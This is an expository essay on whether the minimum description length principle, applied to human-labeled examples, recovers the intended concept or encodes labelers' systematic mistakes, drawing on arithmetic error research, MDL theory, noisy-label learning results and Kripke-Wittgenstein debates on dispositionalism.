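# Does the simplest fit to labeled examples capture the concept or the labelers' mistakes?

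## The question, and how description length trades fit against simplicity

The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a rule for choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. The length counts the bits needed to state the hypothesis and the bits needed to correct it where it doesn't match the data. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle to statistics in 1978, and it serves as a precise form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Some philosophers of language hold a related view, that the correct use of a word is set by the rule that best combines simplicity and agreement with how people use it. When either idea is applied to a record of people's judgments, those that match the chosen rule count as correct and the rest count as mistakes.

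The simplest fit may fail to separate the concept from the labelers' mistakes, because people's mistakes often follow rules too. The shortest description of the labels could describe how people label, errors included, and miss the concept they had in mind.

### A page of sums

Suppose that a pupil who is learning to add hands in this page.

| Problem | Pupil's answer | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|
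| 23 + 14 | 37 | 37 |
| 41 + 52 | 93 | 93 |
| 27 + 15 | 32 | 42 |
| 60 + 28 | 88 | 88 |
| 38 + 46 | 74 | 84 |
| 12 + 35 | 47 | 47 |
| 54 + 33 | 87 | 87 |
| 19 + 63 | 72 | 82 |
| 71 + 16 | 87 | 87 |
| 32 + 45 | 77 | 77 |

The first two columns are a small example of labeled usage, which is a record of cases and the word, answer or rating that people gave to each. Here the cases are problems and the labels are the pupil's answers. At least three hypotheses account for these answers.

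If the pupil means addition by "+", then 32, 74 and 72 are mistakes, and addition is the intended concept, the one the labeler is trying to apply.

Under the *dropped carry* rule, the pupil adds the units, writes down the last digit of the result, and adds the tens without carrying the one. This rule reproduces all ten answers, so none of them counts as a mistake. It describes the labeling process, which is whatever produces the labels. Here, that is a partial grasp of addition that leaves out carrying.

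*Bare list.* The hypothesis pairs each problem with the answer that the pupil wrote, and there is no rule at all.

On the next problem, 45 + 27, addition gives 72, dropped carry gives 62, and the bare list gives no answer. Choosing among them therefore means choosing an extension, the set of all cases, seen and unseen, to which a concept correctly applies. A teacher knows from having taught the lesson that the pupil was trying to add, and that dropped carry explains why some answers were wrong. Someone with only the ten problems and ten answers would need another reason to prefer addition, which fits those answers less well.

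### Slips and systematic mistakes

Suppose the pupil had written 78 for 32 + 45. That problem has no carry, and nothing else on the page resembles the error. It would be a random slip, a mistake that follows no pattern and so has to be listed individually. Dropping the carry is a systematic mistake, because it follows a pattern that a short rule can state.

Research on arithmetic teaching distinguished systematic errors from slips long ago. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on thousands of pupils' tests, many of them in subtraction. They called a pupil's errors systematic if some procedure produces the same wrong answers, and they accepted a procedure only if it generated every answer on the pupil's test, digit for digit. In nearly all cases the procedure was a small change to the correct one. For instance, a pupil might borrow in every column, perhaps after a run of examples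 that all needed borrowing. Pupils also made slips, doing something they had not intended.

The catalog of faulty procedures has grown since. Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MalruleLib*, wrote 101 of them as computer programs, drawing on 67 sources from education research. For example, a pupil who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 has added the numerators and added the denominators, and one who answers 124 to 408 − 384 has borrowed from the hundreds and forgotten to reduce them. Combined with 498 problem templates, the programs can generate over a million worked examples. A few short rules can therefore describe an enormous number of wrong answers, whereas slips would have to be listed one by one.

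A rule that fits a pupil's answers may not be the one the pupil used. A pupil who answers 32 to 27 + 15 may have dropped the carry, or may have ignored the tens digit of the second number and added 27 + 5. The problem 38 + 46 separates the two rules, because dropping the carry gives 74 and ignoring the tens digit gives 44. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proposes follow-up questions of this kind when one answer fits several faulty rules, but cautions that even a successful follow-up does not establish how the pupil was thinking.

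### Measuring a description

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one item out of *n* equally likely items takes log₂ *n* bits, which is three bits for eight items and about ten for a thousand. When some items are more likely than others, an efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an item of probability *p*, so more common items get shorter codes. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed code or programming language.

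Regular data have short descriptions. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a single line of code can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to quote it more or less in full. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. Its description length falls between the other two because a good code can exploit only the imbalance.

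The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then halts. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It is the most general measure of simplicity available, but no program can compute it for arbitrary data. Statisticians who apply MDL therefore use narrower codes, such as those based on polynomials or decision trees, whose lengths they can compute.

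### The two-part code

*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) explains the principle as a problem of sending a message. Two people have a table of the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind on fourteen Saturday mornings. Only the sender also has the column of labels, which record whether each morning suited some activity. Sending that column as it stands takes 14 bits, one for each row. If the weather predicts the label well and the table is long enough, the sender can save bits by transmitting a rule and then listing the rows whose labels it gets wrong. Those rows are called exceptions, and each one adds bits to the message.

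The total length of the message is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where H is the hypothesis and D is the data. L(H) is the cost of stating the rule. L(D | H) is the cost of the labels for a receiver who already has the rule, and when the rule is a definite one, that means the cost of the exceptions. MDL picks the H with the smallest sum. In terms of probability, this is the same as picking the most probable hypothesis after seeing the data, provided that a hypothesis of length L(H) starts with a probability proportional to 2 to the power −L(H).

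In the pupil example, the receiver has the ten problems but not the answers. Under addition, L(H) is the length of the instructions for adding, and L(D | H) is the length needed to flag three problems and give the pupil's answer to each. Under dropped carry, L(H) is the length of the faulty procedure, and L(D | H) is close to zero. For the bare list, L(H) is close to zero, and L(D | H) covers all ten answers. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a hypothesis that describes all the data leaves no room for measurement errors, while an empty one leaves the data to be written out literally, with no generalization.

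A rule that allows exceptions can predict better than one that fits every example. Grünwald illustrates this with a curve through scattered points. For any *n* points, a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 passes through every one, but it typically predicts the next point very badly because it fits the accidents of the sample. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, analyzed a learner that returns the shortest program fitting every label, including the mistaken ones. If random noise flips a share ε of the labels, that program disagrees with a share 2ε(1 − ε) of new labels once the sample is large. With 10 percent noise, it disagrees with 18 percent of new labels, while the underlying rule would disagree with only 10 percent. A rule with a memorized list of exceptions would do better on new cases, but a shorter program replaces the list with an arbitrary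 scrambling function that happens to flip the right cases in the sample. That function also flips new cases that need no correction.

The two-part sum therefore keeps the labelers' mistakes in the list of exceptions, but how many labels end up there depends on the code. Quinlan and Rivest note that a wasteful code for rules leads to rules that are too small, while a wasteful code for exceptions leads to rules that are too large. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that researchers still dispute whether this kind of reasoning carries over to large neural networks, which have enough capacity to memorize their training data.

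Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and not on the data. When data are few, that constant can be larger than any difference in length between the rival hypotheses. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov supposed reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, but copying out ten two-digit answers takes fewer than a hundred bits. For the pupil's page, dropped carry needs extra instructions in a language with addition built in, but it is shorter than correct addition in a language that can only manipulate single digits, because there it is addition with a step left out.

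### Why make simplicity the standard of correct use?

A preference for short descriptions helps statisticians make good predictions. Using the same preference to settle what a word means needs more justification. The argument for it starts from the fact that any finite set of a word's uses fits infinitely many rules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the best-known example, from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. A speaker has never added numbers as large as 57. The speaker's past answers all fit addition, but they fit "quaddition" equally well, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Whatever fact makes "+" mean addition must determine the answer for every pair of numbers, including 68 + 57, and the speaker's past answers don't determine that one.

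Quaddition looks like the wrong sort of candidate, and David Lewis tried to explain why. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural a property is, the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. He took fundamental physics to be the best guide to which properties are perfectly natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts addition with the less natural quaddition, and green with the less natural "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things not observed by then.

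According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams, 2011), Lewis used naturalness to select the correct interpretation of a language. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances fit with people's use against the simplicity of the meanings it assigns. Fit alone cannot select it, because one can change what individual words refer to and compensate elsewhere, so that every whole sentence keeps its truth conditions even though "that puffin" now refers to a small furry creature near Alpha Centauri. The history of science has less exotic cases. Newton's use of "mass" fits rest mass about as well as it fits a quantity that also includes kinetic energy. Anyone who thinks Newton was talking about rest mass all along needs something besides his use of the word to decide between the two.

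The case also rests on the fact that people sometimes use words wrongly. If the correct rule had to match everything people say, nobody could misapply a word. When fit is traded against simplicity, a simple rule can score best even if it contradicts some of what people say. This is attractive, but it also means that the trade-off determines which uses count as mistakes, so the proposal needs testing.

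Lewis's version also depends on the choice of language. One short axiom can state any theory T if the language has a made-up predicate that means "is such that theory T holds", so Lewis had to measure length in a privileged language whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. Ted Sider worried that greenness and grueness may both have only infinite definitions in such a language, in which case neither would be shorter to define. Kripke considered simplicity as an answer to the puzzle and rejected it. He separately objected to any account based on what speakers would say, because speakers are disposed to make mistakes.

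### The exact question

On Rissanen's view, Grünwald explains, there are only models and data, and "noise" is whatever a given model leaves unexplained. Another model could always compress the same data well. For example, the answers 32, 74 and 72 are noise under a model of correct addition, but a model that drops the carry explains them exactly. Vitányi and Li similarly say that the meaningful part of a painting could be the image or the brush strokes, depending on what interests the viewer. MDL was not designed to recover what anyone intended.

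Statisticians expect that if one of the hypotheses generated the data, MDL should find it, given enough examples. With labeled examples, the labeling process generated the labels. If people's only mistakes are random slips, that process is the intended concept plus noise, so finding it means finding the concept. But if their mistakes are systematic, the hypothesis that best predicts the labels includes those mistakes. In the same way, a machine trained on human answers might become a human simulator, which outputs what its labelers would say whether or not it is true.

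Let D be a set of labeled examples, let C be the concept the labelers were trying to apply, and let H* be the hypothesis that minimizes the total description length L(H) + L(D | H) in some fixed language. When does H* have the same extension as C?

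## What description length counts as a mistake

Two pupils, Ida and Tom, each answer a hundred addition problems with numbers from 10 to 99. Ida adds correctly but slips on five problems that have nothing in common. Tom never carries from the units to the tens, so he writes 115 for 58 + 67 instead of 125. Of the hundred possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so Tom gets about 45 problems wrong. Both pupils are trying to add, but the two-part code, which adds the length of a rule to the length of its list of exceptions, gives very different results for their mistakes.

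Take addition as the hypothesis for both. The receiver already has the problems in order, so an exception consists of a problem's position and the pupil's wrong answer. There are C(100, 5), or about 75 million, ways to choose which five problems are wrong. Answers run from 0 to 199, which leaves 199 wrong ones for each problem. The two lists of exceptions cost

Ida: log₂ C(100, 5) + 5 log₂ 199 ≈ 26 + 38 = 64 bits,

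Tom: log₂ C(100, 45) + 45 log₂ 199 ≈ 96 + 344 = 440 bits.

The receiver also needs to know how many exceptions to expect, but that takes about seven bits for either pupil and doesn't affect the comparison.

Tom's answers have a shorter description. In a language with 64 symbols, each symbol takes six bits, so a clause of six or seven symbols that drops the carry takes about 40. Addition with that clause reproduces all of Tom's answers, so it saves about 400 bits. MDL therefore selects the rule with the clause, and under that rule none of Tom's answers are mistakes.

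All of Tom's wrong answers are ten too low, and a clause stating only that would remove the 344 bits used to encode the answers themselves. The remaining 96 bits encode where the wrong answers occur. Adding to the clause that the error happens whenever the units reach ten would remove those too.

Ida's wrong answers almost certainly stay on the list of exceptions, where they count as mistakes. There are more than 2⁶⁴ ways to make five slips on a page like this but fewer than 2⁴⁰ clauses shorter than 40 bits, so fewer than one set of slips in twenty million can have a clause that short. If Tom also made five slips on problems without a carry, addition would need about 478 bits to list fifty exceptions, while the carry-dropping rule would need 40 bits for its clause and 64 for the slips. MDL would then count the five slips as mistakes and the 45 dropped carries as correct.

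### The break-even point

The cost of a list of dropped carries depends on how many problems Tom answers. The cost of the clause does not.

| Problems | Dropped carries | Bits to list them | Bits to state the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 9 | 86 | 40 |
| 100 | 45 | 440 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 4,420 | 40 |

The page of ten sums in the previous section had three dropped carries. With these code lengths, MDL would select the teacher's interpretation of that page, which is that the pupil means addition and got three problems wrong. If the same pattern continued, MDL would no longer select that interpretation by twenty problems.

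The general calculation is short. Suppose a mistake affects a share *p* of cases, each case has *a* possible answers, and the pattern takes *k* bits to state. Over *n* cases, listing the mistakes costs about

*n* [h(*p*) + *p* log₂(*a* − 1)] bits,

where h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the binary entropy, the number of bits per case needed to say which cases are affected. The exact cost is lower by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Stating the pattern costs *k* bits however large *n* is, so it becomes cheaper once *n* passes roughly

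*k* / [h(*p*) + *p* log₂(*a* − 1)].

For Tom, the bracketed expression comes to 4.43 bits per problem, so a 40-bit clause breaks even at about nine problems. With yes-or-no labels, the second term is zero because there is only one possible wrong answer. A pattern that takes 1,000 bits to state breaks even at about 12,400 labels if it affects one case in a hundred, and at about 88,000 if it affects one in a thousand.

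Under description length, a systematic labeling mistake counts as a mistake only while there are few examples. If the pattern behind the mistakes has a finite description, stating it eventually takes fewer bits than listing each mistake, so the shortest description includes the pattern. Collecting more labels from the same people makes this problem worse, although it improves predictions of what those people will say next, because that is what their labels are evidence of.

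*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency more generally. It uses the two-part code, limited to programs that run within a time limit, to divide the information in a dataset into structure, which goes into the rule, and a random remainder. The structure typically grows with the dataset, because a learner can extract more intricate patterns from more data. The structure includes patterns whether or not they matter for any particular task, so it would include Tom's missing carry.

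Under their time limit, one unusual kind of systematic mistake still counts as random. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program, but its output looks random to any observer with limited computing power, and Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly all of that output falls into the random remainder. If a labeler's errors followed such a generator, a realistic learner would have to list them one by one. A mistake like dropping a carry is much easier to detect.

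### Two descriptions of the same answers

To recover addition from the winning rule by deleting the clause about the carry, we would need to know which clause is the mistake.

We can explain Tom's answers in two ways. In one, he means addition and has a faulty carry. In the other, he means a different operation, adding without carrying from the units, and he performs it perfectly. Both explanations give 62 for 45 + 27 and agree on every other pair of numbers, so L(D | H) is the same for both on a page of any length. L(H) can differ with the programming language, as it did for the page of ten sums, but that is a difference in wording. The two are the same function from problems to answers, so they have the same shortest program, and nothing in that program marks any of its lines as an error.

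Deleting every small clause that complicates a simpler rule would not work either, because correct rules have such clauses too. In the Gregorian calendar, every year divisible by four is a leap year, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The exception affects three years in 400. Someone who deleted it as a systematic mistake would make 1900 a leap year. If the exception takes 40 bits to state, MDL would also leave it out until the record covered roughly 600 years, and until then would treat 1900 as a labeling error. Minimizing description length can therefore leave out part of the intended concept when there is little data, as well as include the labelers' mistakes when there is a lot.

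### What the guarantees are about

There are good theoretical reasons for trading fit against simplicity, and they don't require the world to be simple. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a means-ends argument in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Someone choosing a rule from a set of candidates wants its error on the sample to be close to its error on new cases, and wants the rule to be nearly the best in the set. For yes-or-no labels, they can guarantee this for every possible source of data only if the set has limited flexibility, as measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases it can label in every possible way. If the full set is too flexible, they can divide it into a sequence of limited sets and add a penalty to each rule's sample error, with larger penalties for more flexible sets. This gives a weaker guarantee and requires giving up some fit for simplicity.

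In Sterkenburg's example, a camera in a river photographs passing objects. A person labels a sample of the pictures as showing a seabass or not, and an algorithm learns to label the rest. "Error" in the guarantee means the probability of disagreeing with a new label from the same source. If the person mistakes every sea bream for a seabass, the classifier with the lowest error does the same, and the guarantee favors it over a classifier that distinguishes the two fish.

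Someone could use the division into sets to favor addition by putting it in an early set with a small penalty and putting addition without carrying in a later one. But Sterkenburg points out that the theory cannot justify one division over another, since each has the same kind of guarantees. For Tom's answers, the order would only delay the choice of addition without carrying, because the penalties shrink as the sample grows and his 45 percent disagreement with addition does not.

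### Rules that must fit every label

So far the rule could have exceptions. If it can't, it must reproduce even random labeling mistakes, as Manoj and Srebro's shortest program that fits every label does. With 10 percent noise, that program disagrees with 18 percent of new labels, partly because the new labels are noisy too. Measured against the underlying rule, it is wrong on about 10 percent of new cases, the same as the share of sample labels that the noise corrupted.

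Memorizing the corrupted cases would avoid this, but it takes far more bits than the scrambling function that the shortest program uses instead. In the two-part code, the receiver has the problems in order, so a position is enough to identify an exception. A program that has to answer any input must store the exceptional inputs themselves. With 1,000 examples, 10 percent noise and inputs of 1,000 bits each, it would store 100 inputs, or 100,000 bits. Manoj and Srebro show that the scrambling function needs only about 1000 × h(0.1) = 469 bits, apart from small overheads. They number the functions in a huge family, each of which flips the labels of about 10 percent of all inputs, and the program contains only the number of one that fits the sample.

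They call this overfitting "tempered", meaning its error is worse than the best achievable but better than guessing. Overfitting is benign if the error reaches the best achievable level, and catastrophic if the predictions can become worthless. The 18 percent comes from their formula 2ε(1 − ε), which assumes that noise flips every label with the same probability ε. If the noise can depend on the case in any way, and ε is below one half, the disagreement approaches a limit of at most 1 − 2^(−h(ε)), which is about 28 percent for ε = 0.1.

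The formula 2ε(1 − ε) therefore does not cover mistakes like Tom's. The upper bound does, but it limits disagreement with the labels, not with the intended concept. It applies to Tom if the task is changed to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the tens digit of the sum is odd. Dropping the carry lowers that digit by one, which reverses the answer on exactly the carry problems. Relative to addition, ε is 0.45 and the bound is just under 50 percent, which is almost no guarantee. But the bound holds relative to every program, including the one that drops the carry, for which ε is zero. As the data grow, the shortest program must therefore agree with Tom almost everywhere, so it will be wrong about the true sums on about 45 percent of problems.

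The program in that proof is far too slow to run. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) obtained the same two formulas for neural networks, with the number of weights in place of program length. Their networks have weights of 0 or 1 and units that are on or off. A "teacher" network produces the labels, noise flips a share ε of them, and the learner returns the network with the fewest weights that fits all the labels, including the flipped ones. They construct a network that fits these labels, where one part copies the teacher, another stores the flips in roughly *n* h(ε) weights for *n* examples, and the final layers combine the two. Their result also covers a network picked at random from all networks of a given size that fit the labels, even if that size is far more weights than needed.

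The proof requires at least sixteen layers, a sample that is large compared with the square of the number of input bits, and no input that appears with two different labels. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the depth and width their proof needs may be impractical for real datasets. As before, 2ε(1 − ε) applies only when the flips are independent of the case. The theorem also doesn't require the teacher to be the intended concept. If a small network can compute Tom's version of addition, it qualifies as a teacher with no flips.

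### Rules that may have exceptions

If exceptions are allowed and the noise is purely random, ordinary MDL eventually finds the right rule, provided that the rule can be written in the code. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, showed that MDL can fail to find it when the noise depends on the case. They measured description length the same way as in the calculation for Ida and Tom, adding the bits for the rule to log₂ C(*n*, number of exceptions).

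In this construction, each case has a label, decided by a coin toss, and infinitely many yes-or-no features. Each rule gives the value of a single feature as its answer. One rule is good, and infinitely many are bad. Suppose the good rule is wrong on 20 percent of cases and each bad rule on 33 percent. The bad rules' features always match the label on easy cases. On hard cases, which are 66 percent of the total, those features are coin tosses, so the bad rules make all their errors there.

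In a sample of 1,000 cases, about 660 are hard. Any given bad rule gets all of those right with probability 2⁻⁶⁶⁰, but one of the first 2⁶⁶⁰ or so bad rules is likely to do it by luck, and specifying that rule takes about 660 bits. The good rule takes very few bits to specify, but its 200 exceptions take about 1000 × h(0.2) = 722 bits. MDL therefore selects the lucky rule, which will be wrong on 33 percent of new cases. More data do not help, because both description lengths grow in proportion to the sample and each larger sample is likely to have its own lucky rule. Grünwald and Langford prove that the error of the selected rule can come arbitrarily close to h(0.2)/2, or 36 percent, even though a rule with 20 percent error is always available.

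This happens because the code assumes the best rule errs at the same rate on every kind of case. When that assumption is false, statisticians call the model misspecified. The result still holds in a variant of the example where the good rule is always right on easy cases and errs only on hard ones, as one would expect of a human labeler. In these examples, MDL selects a coincidence in the sample rather than the intended concept or a pattern in the labelers' mistakes.

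The result depends on having infinitely many rules and a code that gives short descriptions even to rules far down the list. Codes that give later rules longer descriptions reduce the possible gap, and Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that sensible codes for the kinds of rules people use in practice may avoid the problem. They also show that another way of balancing sample error against description length reaches the best available error. This method is based on the same kind of guarantee that Sterkenburg discusses.

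That raises the question of how heavily to weight simplicity. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, answer it for yes-or-no labels by minimizing

λ L(H) + L(D | H),

where ordinary MDL has λ = 1. They calculate the worst error that the chosen rule can approach as the sample grows, over all codes and all sources of data, when the code can state some rule with error ε.

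| Weight on the rule's length | Worst limiting error |
|---|---|
| λ shrinks toward 0 | Can approach 100 percent |
| λ = 1 | 1 − 2^(−h(ε)), or 39 percent for ε = 0.2 |
| λ fixed above 1 | Closer to ε as λ rises, but always above it |
| λ grows like √*n* | ε, the best available |
| λ greater than about 10*n* | Can approach 50 percent |

At λ = 1, this raises Grünwald and Langford's figure from 36 percent to 39 percent and shows that 39 percent is the maximum. With purely random label noise, ordinary MDL eventually reaches ε, but no single sample size is large enough for all such problems.

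The weight √*n* solves the problem of lucky rules, but it doesn't remove Tom's missing carry. With that weight, the 40-bit clause counts as 40√*n* bits, and listing his mistakes still takes about 4.43*n* bits, so the heavier weight only moves the break-even point from about nine problems to about 82. Zhu and Srebro's guarantee implies that some such point must exist. Under that guarantee, the method's error, counted against the labels, is no higher than that of any rule that can be written in the code. In the yes-or-no version of Tom's task, the rule that drops the carry has an error of zero, so a method that kept to addition forever would violate the guarantee.

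A weight proportional to *n* could keep the clause out permanently. But the clause takes 40 bits to state and saves 4.43 bits per problem, which is more per bit than most rules save. Addition saves only about 3.2 bits per problem compared with a bare list of Tom's answers, so a weight high enough to exclude the clause would also exclude addition, unless addition takes fewer than about 29 bits to state. It could be that short in a language with addition built in, but then excluding only the clause would depend on the choice of language.

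### Measuring error against the intended concept

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, study the harder problem in which mistakes can depend on the case in any way. They measure error against the true labels, which the learner never sees. For each kind of case, they ask how strongly the observed labels favor the right answer. The strength of this signal is zero if the most common observed label is wrong.

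It therefore matters whether Tom is consistent. Suppose he drops the carry only one time in five. His mistakes still have a pattern, and a rule that allows for chance could state it as "drops one carry in five". But his most common answer to each carry problem is the correct one. The signal strength is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and given enough of his answers, a learner that picks the best-fitting rule from a suitably limited set will arrive at addition. If he drops three carries in five, the signal is zero and the same learner arrives at addition without carrying. Likewise, when answers from a group of labelers are pooled, a bias is outvoted only if a minority of them share it.

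Suppose there are *K* possible labels, and the signal may be absent on a share ε of cases. Zhu and colleagues then prove that no learning method can guarantee an error less than ε(*K* − 1)/*K* above the best achievable, however many labeled examples it receives. For Tom's original answers, with 200 possible labels and 45 percent of cases affected, this limit is about 44.8 percentage points. The simplest approach, fitting the labels as if they contained no mistakes, comes close to the limit, with an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for two labels, with a lower bound proportional to the amount of noise.

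These limits concern what a method can guarantee across all the concepts that might underlie the labels. A program that always added correctly would be right about what Tom is trying to compute. It would be wrong about a pupil who had learned a different operation, addition without carrying, and whose page looked exactly like Tom's. A learner needs information from outside the page to tell the two pupils apart.

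A learner may need very little information to choose the right rule. If addition and addition without carrying are the only candidates, one trusted answer to 45 + 27 is enough. But the learner has to know that the answer is trusted. If someone simply added the correct answer, 72, to a thousand of Tom's answers, MDL would keep the rule that drops the carry and list 72 as an exception, which would add about 18 bits to the description.

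## Kripke's objection that speakers are disposed to make mistakes

Tom's page holds only a hundred of the answers he would give. Nobody has asked him for 346 + 238, but if someone did, he would write 574 instead of 584. A disposition is what a speaker would say if asked. Tom has far more dispositions than recorded answers, so they might indicate whether he means addition or a different operation by "+", even though the page doesn't.

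Dispositionalism is the view that speakers' dispositions determine what their words mean. On the simplest version, a speaker means addition by "+" if and only if the speaker would answer any question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. Dispositionalists aim to explain meaning in more basic terms, so they have to describe the dispositions without using notions such as meaning, intention or belief.

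The view looks like a good answer to Kripke's puzzle about quaddition, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. When a speaker answers 125 to 68 + 57 for the first time, Kripke's skeptic replies that the speaker has always meant quaddition by "+" and should have said 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the skeptic lets the speaker remember every past sum and know every fact about their own mind and behavior. The speaker only has to name the fact that makes the skeptic wrong. The speaker's past answers can't be that fact, because they fit both functions. But if anyone had asked for 68 + 57 a year ago, the speaker would have said 125, which fits only addition.

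Kripke raised several objections to this answer. Speakers have no dispositions for numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Meaning concerns what a speaker should say rather than what the speaker is disposed to say. Speakers are also disposed to make mistakes.

### The speaker who forgets to carry

Smith regularly forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that her answer is wrong, given what she means by "+". But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function that gives 28 for 19 and 19, namely addition without carrying, and this answer and all her others are right.

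Smith makes the same mistake as Tom, and MDL, like simple dispositionalism, counted that mistake as correct. But MDL set aside Ida's five unrelated slips, which simple dispositionalism can't do because it requires the function a speaker means to fit her dispositions perfectly. If Ida would have slipped on those problems, then on this view her "+" means a function that differs from addition on all five.

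Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, gives an example from outside arithmetic. On a dark night, a speaker sees a cow that looks like a horse and calls it a "horse", and is disposed to do so whenever the light is bad enough and the cow looks enough like a horse. On the simple view, "horse" then means *horse or cow*. Boghossian adds that the view makes error impossible by definition, because whatever a speaker is disposed to say counts as right.

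The objection assumes that Smith means addition. Pérez Otero (2016) makes this assumption explicit in *Respuestas disposicionalistas al problema wittgensteiniano-kripkeano sobre el significado*, noting that someone whose answers were so odd that they had plainly never learned what "+" means would not be a counterexample. A dispositionalist could insist that Smith never learned it either. That reply is acceptable for one pupil, but the dispositionalist would have to give it for the cow in the dark too, and for every other error that people make regularly. Most dispositionalists have instead tried to separate the dispositions that determine meaning from the ones that don't.

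### Ideal conditions

According to Boghossian, such a separation requires a property that a disposition has exactly when it is a disposition to use the word correctly, and we must be able to describe that property without mentioning meaning or belief. A natural candidate is that the speaker would show the disposition in ideal conditions, such as when sober and rested, in good light and with plenty of time. Fred Dretske suggested the conditions in which the speaker learned the word, and other philosophers suggested those in which the speaker's mind works as it evolved to.

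Kripke objects that nobody can tell what people would say if they had bigger brains. Boghossian defends dispositionalists by comparing their idealization to those accepted in science. We can know how the volume of ideal gases would vary with pressure, even though nobody knows everything that would be true if gases were ideal. He also gives an example of an idealization that fails. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much larger and faster, but that doesn't mean any actual tortoise has the ability to overtake one.

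Tom is in the same position as the tortoise. He still writes 62 for 45 + 27 when he is rested, sober and unhurried, because interference isn't causing his mistake. He may well have picked it up in the lesson where he learned the plus sign, so Dretske's conditions don't remove it. The ideal conditions would have to include better teaching, specifically of addition.

Kripke also argues that appealing to ideal conditions is circular. A clear-headed speaker who meant quaddition would answer 5 to 68 + 57, so ideal conditions lead to 125 only for someone who already means addition. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, connects this charge with Andrea Guardo's question of why sober dispositions should determine meaning, given that people answer differently when they are drunk or exhausted. Replying that people get sums right when sober presupposes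 the standard of correctness that the dispositions were supposed to provide.

Boghossian adds that a speaker's beliefs can cause mistakes even in good viewing conditions. Neil, wide awake and in perfect light, sees a currawong, a black-and-white Australian bird, and calls it a magpie because he believes that magpies look like that. He could make the same error because he believes that magpies are the only birds in the area, or because he trusts someone who told him that this one is a magpie. Countless sets of background beliefs could lead to it. To exclude them all, we would have to describe the ideal conditions partly in terms of what Neil believes, and a theory that is meant to explain the content of beliefs can't do that. This argument is hard to answer because many systematic mistakes do come from what people believe, and better light doesn't prevent them.

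### Normal situations

Jared Warren offered the most discussed recent version of dispositionalism in 2020. He avoids the word "ideal" and, as Berg explains, relies on three conditions. A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with their general cognitive functioning. A disposition is *general* if the speaker shows it in the overwhelming majority of situations of some class. An answer is *stable* if the share of other answers approaches zero as the speaker makes more independent attempts. A speaker means addition by "+" if their disposition to give the sum is general and stable across normal situations. Removing oxygen would change a speaker's answers, as removing interference can, so Warren needs a reason not to count oxygen as interference, and he appeals to the circumstances in which human cognition evolved and developed.

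These conditions work well for slips. In Warren's example, a man forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long sum. He would carry it on nearly every other attempt, so the omission counts as a mistake. The stability condition is demanding if read strictly, because someone who slipped on one attempt in twenty forever would not meet it. But the idea behind it is sound, because a slip is unlikely to recur when the speaker tries again.

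Tom leaves out the carry every time. His disposition to do this is as general and stable as Ludwig's disposition to carry, and it operates in normal situations, so by Warren's conditions Tom doesn't mean addition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more abstract objection. Suppose Jones meets all of Warren's conditions for meaning addition. She might mean addition and be answering correctly, or she might mean one of infinitely many other functions and be making mistakes that always happen to produce the sum. The notion of a normal situation would have to exclude all of those other functions, and it is hard to see how it could unless we stipulate that Jones means addition.

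A defender of Warren can reply that the alternative is empty, because meaning addition consists in having this disposition. The reply is consistent, but it implies that no one can be stably wrong in a normal situation, and Smith seems to be. But Warren himself concedes that "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net", so errors can occur even in normal situations. Berg asks what makes them errors if the speaker's dispositions in those situations set the standard.

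Berg also gives an example in which nothing is abnormal. A speaker can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elm". The speaker knows that they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. By Warren's conditions, "elm" means *elm or beech* for this speaker, who therefore never misuses it.

Frequency is also a poor guide to correctness because rare cases can be correct. Someone who usually uses "bank" for financial banks makes no mistake when they occasionally use it for river banks. The year 1900 correctly had no leap day, although most years divisible by four have one.

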